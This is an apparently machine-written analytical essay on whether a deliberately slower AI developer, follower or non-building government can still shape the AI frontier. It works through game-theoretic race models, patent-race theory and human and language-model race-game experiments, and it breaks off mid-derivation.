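# Can a deliberately slower group of AI developers still influence the frontier?

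## The question, and what counts as staying relevant

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each is trying to build the next one first. Many people, including some who run those companies, think this competition leaves too little time to make the systems safe. A government, company or coalition that shares this worry can choose to develop AI more slowly than it could. Executives, officials and researchers disagree about whether such a group would still have any influence on the most capable systems.

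Today's AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers need computing power, or *compute*, to train, test and run models, and the largest models need so much that few developers can afford to compete. People can use a *closed* model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, while anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. This difference matters a good deal for influence, because the developer of a closed model can later add a safeguard or shut the service down, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

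The *frontier* means the most capable models in existence at a given time. Outsiders can rank only the models they can use, so published rankings describe the public frontier and may miss stronger models that companies have not released.

*Lag* is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching the same level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing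 Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting to that day instead makes the lag at launch 52 days.

A *slower bloc* is one or more states or companies that choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. A country that lags because it lacks chips or engineers is not a slower bloc.

### Three positions

A slower bloc can stand in one of three places, and people who argue about "slowing down" often have different ones in mind.

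A *slowing leader* starts ahead and gives up part of its lead. Anthropic is the current example, on a small scale. It has postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants the time to protect the new model's weights and to work on alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend; no security incident forced the change. The six-week (42-day) delay is a little under half of the 93 days by which Kimi trailed in December, though starting training late may not push back the release by the same amount.

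A *deliberate follower* builds models but stays behind the frontier by choice. Clear present-day examples are hard to find, and the nearest is Microsoft. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer in April 2025 that the company's strategy was to play "a very tight second" and build models three to six months behind the best. His reasons were financial. According to NBC San Diego, he said that meeting a specific need costs less once others have gone first. Semafor reported that by June 2026 Microsoft had dropped the idea and was hurrying to build its own frontier models. Moonshot is certainly a follower, but it has released a model within a few points of the best American ones, so it does not seem to be holding back.

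A *non-builder* has no model near the frontier and acts by other means. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter on its website whose signatories called on all frontier laboratories to agree at once on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laboratories would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. *Pacing* means holding frontier development to a speed that safety work can match. The signatories did not see such an agreement as a replacement for state, federal or international action. New York is an imperfect example because nobody expected a state to train a frontier model, but most of the world's governments are in the same position.

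The answer may differ for a leader, a deliberate follower and a non-builder, because each has different means of influence. A leader that slows down delays the frontier directly, but only until someone overtakes it. Amodei applies this limit to countries, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian states, chiefly China, before those companies pull ahead. A deliberate follower doesn't change when the frontier arrives, so it needs another route to influence, such as a product that customers prefer or enough skill to test other developers' models. A non-builder has no lead, so its influence depends on having something that builders want and cannot easily get elsewhere. Evidence that a few months' lead allows useful safety work would therefore be good news for Anthropic but of almost no use to the New York legislators.

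A group can also move from one position to another. A leader that slows for long enough becomes a follower, and a follower that falls far enough behind is left with only the tools of a non-builder, which it probably hasn't prepared to use.

### Relevance as a counterfactual

A slower bloc is relevant if the leaders' behaviour, or the outcome, would differ without it. Amodei applies a similar test to his own company, Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the idea behind it was to lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company.

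The definition excludes much that looks like influence, including public praise. On 12 September 2026, within nine hours of Amodei publishing an essay in favour of a slower pace, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed it (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). The essay made Anthropic relevant only if, because of it, one of those three companies delayed a training run or adopted a safeguard. Being consulted doesn't count either if officials attend every meeting but no release date changes. Nor does being a large customer always count, because a government that spends billions on AI services but would buy them on any terms gives the seller no reason to change the terms.

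The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the world without the bloc. Embedded evaluators are one example. They are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to taking them on without waiting for anyone else. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI made the same commitment within days, which suggests that Anthropic influenced it. But Huamani also reports that OpenAI had published a long text in favour of mandatory national safety requirements shortly before the essay appeared, so OpenAI was already heading in that direction and might have made the commitment anyway. A fair guess is that Anthropic's step made OpenAI's commitment earlier and more specific, but the dates don't show by how much.

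A developer can also stay relevant without doing good. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it leads, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic could pass the counterfactual test both because rivals copied its practices and because they sped up to catch it.

The baseline is also ambiguous, because "without it" can mean that the group never existed, which is the comparison Amodei makes, or that the same group exists and races at full speed. The first comparison is enough to show that a group matters. A group deciding whether to slow down also needs the second, because it may be relevant at either speed and wants to know how much influence it would lose by going slower.

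### Whoever builds first decides, or needs permission

The simplest reason to expect a slower group to lose influence is that whoever builds the most powerful system first decides what happens with it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out this objection in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), crediting a version of it to the blogger Scott Alexander, before arguing against it. According to the objection, calls for caution mostly slow down the people who listen to them, so the careless arrive first and the outcome for everyone depends on their competence and values. Applied to companies, this becomes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses that label for the American laboratories in 2026. Recursive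 self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, strengthens the argument because a small lead might then keep growing. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry.

The simplest reason to doubt the argument is that AI developers depend on customers, chip suppliers, money, staff, and governments that let them operate. Grace lists people who could slow AI without building any, including researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers. She also thinks her opponents habitually treat any pressure as unlimited, when real incentives are finite and can be outweighed. Her evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people held back. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists organised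 a moratorium on early recombinant DNA work. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of humans, even without an explicit agreement, although Grace thinks the technology would make a country more competitive.

These cases show that profit alone does not force a technology into existence, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the first builder decides how safe the technology will be. A vaccine maker that waits loses sales, but it does not let a rival decide how safe everyone's vaccines will be. Few people in those fields believed that the race had a final winner. Many people in AI believe theirs does, and that belief is enough to make them hurry even if it is false.

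AI builders clearly depended on other people in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found long-hidden flaws in widely used software, which Axios says pushed the Trump administration into becoming the industry's gatekeeper. Amodei reports that companies almost always take more interest in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say it drew them to Anthropic.

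The two arguments differ mostly on timing. Both sides can accept that a developer needs chips, staff and permission today, but they disagree about whether anyone can use that dependence before a lead becomes permanent. Customers and regulators have time to act if a three-month lead is still three months a year later, but if the lead compounds, the company may no longer need them by the time they try to bargain.

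### The frontier in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on the index that Raschka uses, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, about six months behind. The other large American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and Amodei describes the US frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The order changes with the measure used. Willison noted that when Kimi launched in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on a different scale, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. The leading companies now ask for a slowdown. Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement urging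 the US government to back an international effort to make one possible, though The Decoder reported that they did not ask for a stop. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on shared limits so that cautious ones are not left behind. No company has offered to give up its place alone, though two have slowed briefly. Anthropic did so for six weeks, and OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

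### Four questions for the historical cases

In other industries and other arms races, many groups have held back, and only some of them still got what they wanted. We can compare these cases only if we ask the same questions about each. Microsoft's time as a deliberate follower shows how the questions work.

1. Was the group behind by choice? A group that could not keep up offers no evidence about the price of restraint, and the size of the lag does not reveal which kind of group it was. In 2025 Suleyman called a lag of a few months a strategy. In 2026 he told Semafor, as a mark of progress, that Microsoft was level with the state of the art of "just a few months ago". The distance had hardly changed, but the company was now trying to close it.
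2. What did it control? This might be a market, a component, a body of skilled people or a legal permission. Microsoft had many of the processors that AI training requires, and its early funding of OpenAI had won it exclusive rights to that company's models. It could afford to wait because it already had a frontier model to sell, which few followers can count on.
3. Who changed their behaviour? It has to be the leaders, or somebody whose decisions bind them. The savings that Suleyman described went to Microsoft, and they gave no frontier developer a reason to act differently.
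4. How long did the change last? Microsoft's restraint was over in little more than a year. Anthropic has promised six weeks and may extend them. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials held for about three decades, and alignment research that needs years to mature would get far more out of a rule like that than out of a pause that ends in January.

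## What a slower player changes in a race

Whether a pause like Anthropic's changes the race depends on how rivals respond, and game theory offers a way to work that out. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It can be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much caution a leader can afford

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this probability.

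A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the leader and the runner-up Δ. To win, the runner-up has to set its safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader has chosen *s*, the runner-up can therefore win with a safety level just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore goes up to that limit and no further:

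leader's safety level = Δ / *e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. When enmity is at its highest, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety, which is the limit Amodei sets for democracies. With less enmity it can spend more than its lead, because the runner-up would rather lose to a careful rival than win by a reckless gamble.

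Under the formula, a runner-up can also raise the leader's safety level by holding back. With three teams at capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2. If the team at 0.8 drops to 0.5 and everyone can see it, the leader's gap over its nearest rival grows to 0.5, and its safety level rises to 0.5. Dropping further has no added effect, because the other team at 0.5 would then be the nearest rival.

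### A third team with no chance of winning

As long as the other two teams hold their places, the team at 0.5 doesn't appear in the formula. It could overtake under the same condition as the runner-up, but with its own, larger gap in place of Δ. The leader has already cut its safety level far enough to hold off the runner-up, and at that level the third team has even less to gain from a gamble. The leader would still choose 0.2 if the third team were much better or much worse than 0.5, or took perfect precautions.

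This changes if the third team is more hostile than the others. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the algebra also works if enmity varies between teams. If the runner-up is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4. A third team that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would overtake the leader at any safety level above 0.3, so the leader has to lower its level to 0.3.

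A third team also matters if nobody knows how good it is. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has the same chance of winning and chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. With μ and *e* both at 1, a third team lowers everybody's safety level from a half to a third. If capabilities are random but public, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 75%, because a third team might turn out to be close to the leader. (If teams know only their own capability, an extra team can lower the risk, provided that skill matters much more than risk-taking.)

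In nearly all of these cases, the third team influences the race only by making it more dangerous, which a cautious bloc is unlikely to want. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams instead. A weak team could help build trust, but the model doesn't include a way for it to do so.

### A front-runner that pauses while the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop racing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at practically all economically useful thinking. In the paper's model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a level of 0.85,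 meaning a 15% chance that people lose control of the system if that state wins. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of such a disaster at 10% or more.

Four other quantities decide what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where it gets nothing.
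- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win. It falls on both states and can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, sets how easily luck can overturn a lead.

If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in capability, the amount of safety it gave up. With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the front-runner's chance of winning, *P*, is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If the front-runner pauses alone, its effective lead shrinks to 0.05 and its chance of winning falls to 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. Each racing state's contribution to the chance of losing control is 15% of its chance of winning.

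| Front-runner | Laggard | Front-runner wins | Control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 88% | 0% |
| pauses | races | 62% | 5.7% |
| races | pauses | 97% | 14.6% |
| races | races | 88% | 15% |

The states' choices depend on *C*. With *W* set to 1, the loser gets nothing. If the laggard races, the front-runner expects 0.62 − 0.057*C* from pausing and 0.75 − 0.15*C* from racing, so it prefers to pause when *C* is above about 1.35. If the front-runner pauses, the laggard expects 0.12 from pausing too and 0.32 − 0.057*C* from racing, so it prefers to race when *C* is below about 3.56.

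Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In this example, both states race when *C* is below 1.35 (Preemption), the front-runner pauses and the laggard races when *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56 (Subversion), and both pause when *C* is above 3.56 (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Trust, appears when the states are nearly level. With no gap and *C* between about 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and each state will pause only if it expects the other to.

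The Subversion world matters most for a slowing leader. There, the leader's pause persuades nobody, but it lowers the chance of losing control from 15% to 5.7%, because the leader will probably still win and its own system will be safe. The pause also lowers the leader's chance of winning by 26 percentage points. A slowing leader can therefore pass the counterfactual test without changing any rival's behaviour, as long as its lead is large enough to survive the pause.

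A laggard that pauses while the front-runner races only lowers the risk from 15% to 14.6%. But in this example, the front-runner would pause too, whatever *C* is, because against a laggard that pauses it expects 0.88 from pausing and at most 0.83 from racing. A deliberate follower could therefore end the race by removing the front-runner's reason to hurry, but only if the front-runner believes the follower will hold back. A bare promise to do so isn't very credible when *C* is below 3.56, because the laggard then does better by racing once the front-runner has paused.

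Several of the model's assumptions favor pausing. A "paused" state still builds superintelligence and can still win, because pausing here means developing carefully, which lowers capability by a fixed 0.15. If it lowered capability by 0.3, a front-runner that paused alone would win only 27% of the time. The states also choose only once, and the race ends when one of them wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which the next section uses, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Roussel and colleagues' model also has only two states, so it can't show how many countries a treaty needs before a pause will hold. They expect that pausing would be rational less often with more players.

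The laggard is more willing to join a pause when it is less certain and when the prize is smaller. If σ doubles to 0.2, it will join once *C* passes about 1.6 instead of 3.6. If *W* instead falls to 0.7, it will join once *C* passes about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues also think that governments' estimates of *C* have been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. That evidence is weak because *C* is a ratio, which may not have risen if governments now value winning more as well as fearing a catastrophe more.

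### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan's model comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V* to the state that deployed it. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

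deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever π*V* is larger than *I*, however large *D* is. Suppose *I* is 1, π is 0.8 and *D* is 10. The state then deploys if the prize is worth more than 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 3.75. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If *D* is 100, the lower figure stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring deployment.

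The two models differ on what happens when a player waits. In Tan's comparison, a state that holds back sees its rival deploy an equally dangerous system at once, so waiting does not reduce the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. Tan's logic therefore fits a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy much better than it fits a leader that is several months ahead. Tan makes a similar point, writing that if a leader could reliably verify that its rival was far behind, it could go back to weighing costs and benefits. But he also expects that if a laggard learned that the leader was about to deploy, it might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

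In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's gains an extra benefit from deploying first, which he calls the "saviour premium". It equals *D* × (π of its own system − π of the rival's). With *D* at 10 and safety estimates of 0.8 and 0.7, the premium is 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The people who worry most about catastrophe and trust themselves most therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan cites Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier as an example.

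The premium can also be negative. A state that believes the leader's system is safer than its own has a reason to stay behind, which gets stronger as *D* grows. With the two estimates swapped, the prize has to be worth about 2.9 before the state tries to deploy first, compared with 1.4 if it thought the leader's system was no safer than its own. So a leader that can prove its system is safe may persuade others to follow at a distance, but only if they don't care much who wins.

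Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In the example, a binding promise to give the loser 40% of the prize would remove the suicide region. So would a deposit, worth twice the cost of the catastrophe, that a state would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum against the end of civilisation, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

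### When a follower gives up, and when it jumps ahead

A state or company that falls behind may also leave the race altogether. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes when a firm would do so. In its simplest case, two firms want the same patent, and one starts slightly earlier. The chance of discovery grows with experience. Research would be profitable for one firm working alone, but it would lose money if both kept going until one made the discovery.

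The later firm gives up immediately, however small the head start. The earlier firm will be the first to have enough experience that continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does. From then on, the later firm could expect only losses and would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm leaves at the start to save its money. This holds even though discovery is random, because the later firm might have almost as good a chance as its rival but can never become the favourite.

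A follower stays in the race if it can *leapfrog* the leader, meaning overtake it in knowledge. This can happen when research has several stages. If the firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the patent itself, the less experienced firm may make that invention first, and the former leader may then drop out.

It can also happen when progress is hidden. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress one period late, and can stand still, take one step, or sprint, which means taking two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Firms that are level both sprint, at least when the finish is not too far off. A firm that is two steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one step at a time. When the gap is one step, both firms have to be unpredictable, because the follower would sprint and catch up if the leader always went slowly, and would quit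 if the leader always sprinted, making the sprinting a waste of money.

Suppose the patent is worth 10, a single step costs 0.5, a double step costs 2, and the leader has one step to go. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 60% of the time, while the follower quits 70% of the time and sprints the other 30%. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, any firm that is behind always quits.

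In these models, a leader slows down when its follower is visibly and hopelessly behind. AI in 2026 doesn't fit them well. Companies keep some models unreleased, so nobody can see exactly who is ahead, and a new method can make an old lead worth less. *Preemption* here also requires a prize that only one firm can win, but AI developers that are months behind still sell their models. *Preemption Games with Private Information* analyses races in which firms keep their progress secret, which is closer to the situation of AI companies.

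In the simplest version of the race in the 1983 paper, a firm that stops research has to leave for good. This suggests that a bloc that deliberately releases weaker models could still jump ahead at the next stage if it keeps up its research, but probably not if it closes its laboratories. The leader knows this too, so it has less reason to relax when a follower can still jump ahead.

### How people and language models play the race

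Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and based their main analysis on 338 of them, 44% of whom were South African. Each person played the role of a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

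The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only the winners then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

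People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. At 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, compared with 6.8 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Play was no safer at 90% than at 60% (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations), and players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For someone otherwise undecided, that is a rise from 50% to 57%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left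 out players' first moves (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The opponent's last move had a stronger and more reliable effect. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, an otherwise undecided player chose Unsafe about 65% of the time. This suggests that a slower player's visible restraint could make a rival more careful, though the evidence is only a correlation.

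The game makes following look better than it would actually be. At the 90% maximum, the best strategy in the researchers' simplified model is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole game and never wins the prize, but also never risks a loss. In real life, lagging behind would not protect a country from an AI catastrophe.

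Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Each model's behaviour also varied less than the human players' did.

Being behind had no consistent effect on how often models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63% when it led and 50% when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect the game itself causes this reversal, since players who often choose Unsafe are more likely to be ahead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt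 gave its executive a personality.

It isn't clear that such players understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its rules. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters also changed how the model played in some versions, although the rules were the same. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how people or governments would behave. It is more useful as a caution to anyone who plans to let AI agents make competitive decisions, because a line in the prompt can matter more than the incentives.

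### From games to states

Roussel and colleagues' model is a counterexample to the common claim that racing is always the rational choice for a state, and Tan's is a counterexample to the claim that a large enough danger will make everybody stop. But we can't tell from either model which kind of race the United States and China are in. In the worked example, the laggard races when *C* is 3 and pauses when it is 4, and nobody can measure a government's fear of catastrophe that precisely.

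States also differ from the players in important ways. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government consists of many people with their own aims, and that a president who faces an election every four years may not choose what is best for the country over twenty years. The people in the experiment played for a few pounds and could not talk to each other or sign an agreement. They also faced a private risk, whereas governments worry about a shared danger.

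In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the third team has no influence because a team can only have a capability and choose a safety level. The model's most important omission is that the team can't refuse to sell chips, close its market, inspect anyone's models or offer the runner-up a reason to stop. The result does show that a group far from the frontier gains no influence merely by developing AI slowly or carefully, but the model doesn't test whether a group that controls something the leaders need would have influence.

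The models are more informative about the companies at the front. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a gap of a few months leaves the leader little room for safety precautions unless enmity is low. In Roussel and colleagues' model, nearly level players who fear a catastrophe enough are in the Trust world, where each will pause if it expects the others to. The companies' calls for a joint slowdown fit that description fairly well, but a company with no intention of slowing down could have made the same call without giving anything up. It would be better evidence if a company accepted checks on its own training runs before it knew whether its rivals would.

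## When the leader is the one that slows down

Most players in the models above choose only once, but AI companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (24 September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh analysed when two firms in that kind of race, caring only about profit, would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them to.

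### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk can grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

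A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed, minus β times its rival's speed. Because α is larger than β, two firms that advance together both earn more as time passes. The firms discount future profit at a rate *r*. In the main example, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate *k* and runs a constant risk *h* of ending is then worth

1 / (*r* + *h* − *k*)

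Suppose *h* = 0.9 above the threshold, so a firm there has about a 41% chance of surviving one unit of time. If two level firms race, their profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1, and racing is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3448 to each. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed 0.5, their profits grow at only 0.5 but they run no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but each may still race.

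Which of these happens depends on two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make racing exactly as good or bad as it really is:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α = 1

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow to the threshold. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up when it slows alone, which is larger because its rival's progress continues to hurt it.

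- When the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms cannot pace for good. Either would gain by racing, whatever the other did.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The example, at 0.9, falls here.
- Above 1, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Pacing is still an equilibrium, and permanent racing no longer is.

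Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, they would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a constant risk of 0.9 would be enough to rule out permanent racing. *g* is fixed in the model, but in practice a group with no frontier model could try to raise it by paying for alignment research, as long as the frontier companies used the results.

### What the follower does next

In the example, the leader is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.2, and the follower is at 0.1. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 and the follower keeps racing, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the value of slowing and of racing to the leader, as a multiple of its current profit rate. The first row is Fudenberg and Koh's own comparison, and the others follow from their formulas with a constant risk of 0.9.

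| What the follower does | Leader slows | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Races for good | 0.3396 | 0.3448 |
| Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 | 0.3448 |
| Moves at three-quarters speed until level, then paces | 0.3757 | 0.3774 |
| Stops for good | 0.5000 | 0.5263 |

If the follower always races, slowing gives the leader a short safe period but loses it the lead, so the leader does slightly better by racing at once. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, slowing is clearly better. The leader has to guess which kind of follower it faces. Slowing loses it 0.005 if the follower keeps racing and gains it 0.025 if the follower paces, so slowing is worthwhile if the leader thinks the chance of pacing is above about 17%.

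The confidence the leader needs before it will wait rises quickly with the size of its lead, because a longer lead means a longer wait. With a lead of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the leader needs to be about 48% confident. With a lead above 0.29, it would not wait even if it were certain.

The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to a slower bloc. A leader may wait for a follower that moves quickly, but waiting is less attractive if the follower moves slowly, and the leader prefers to race if the follower stops altogether. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a follower therefore has a reason to race until it catches up. The leader then holds back because it knows its rival would respond to racing by racing too. A follower that stays behind on purpose removes this threat, so the leader can race without provoking a response.

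This is the reverse of what happens in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a laggard's pause can remove the front-runner's reason to hurry. Their front-runner hurries because it might lose, while Fudenberg and Koh's leader hurries because a more capable product earns more, whether or not anyone is chasing it. Real developers have both motives. I expect earnings to matter more between companies with paying customers, and the risk of losing to matter more between governments that fear each other, so a deliberate follower probably has less influence over a company than over a rival state.

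Starting late also makes pacing harder. A pause leaves existing models in place, and if those are already above the threshold, they stay dangerous until safety work catches up. With a constant risk of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause only if the frontier were less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a gap that safety work would close in 0.12 units of time. If the gap were larger, they would keep racing despite the danger.

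### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a delay *L*. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races permanently once it sees that the rival has sped up.

A firm that cheats therefore has *L* units of time in which it races and its rival still paces. During that spell its profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and if the spell lasted for ever, cheating would be worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1.5) = 1/2.4. After the rival finds out, both race, which is worth 1/2.9. Putting the two stages together gives

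value of cheating = 1/2.4 − e^(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)

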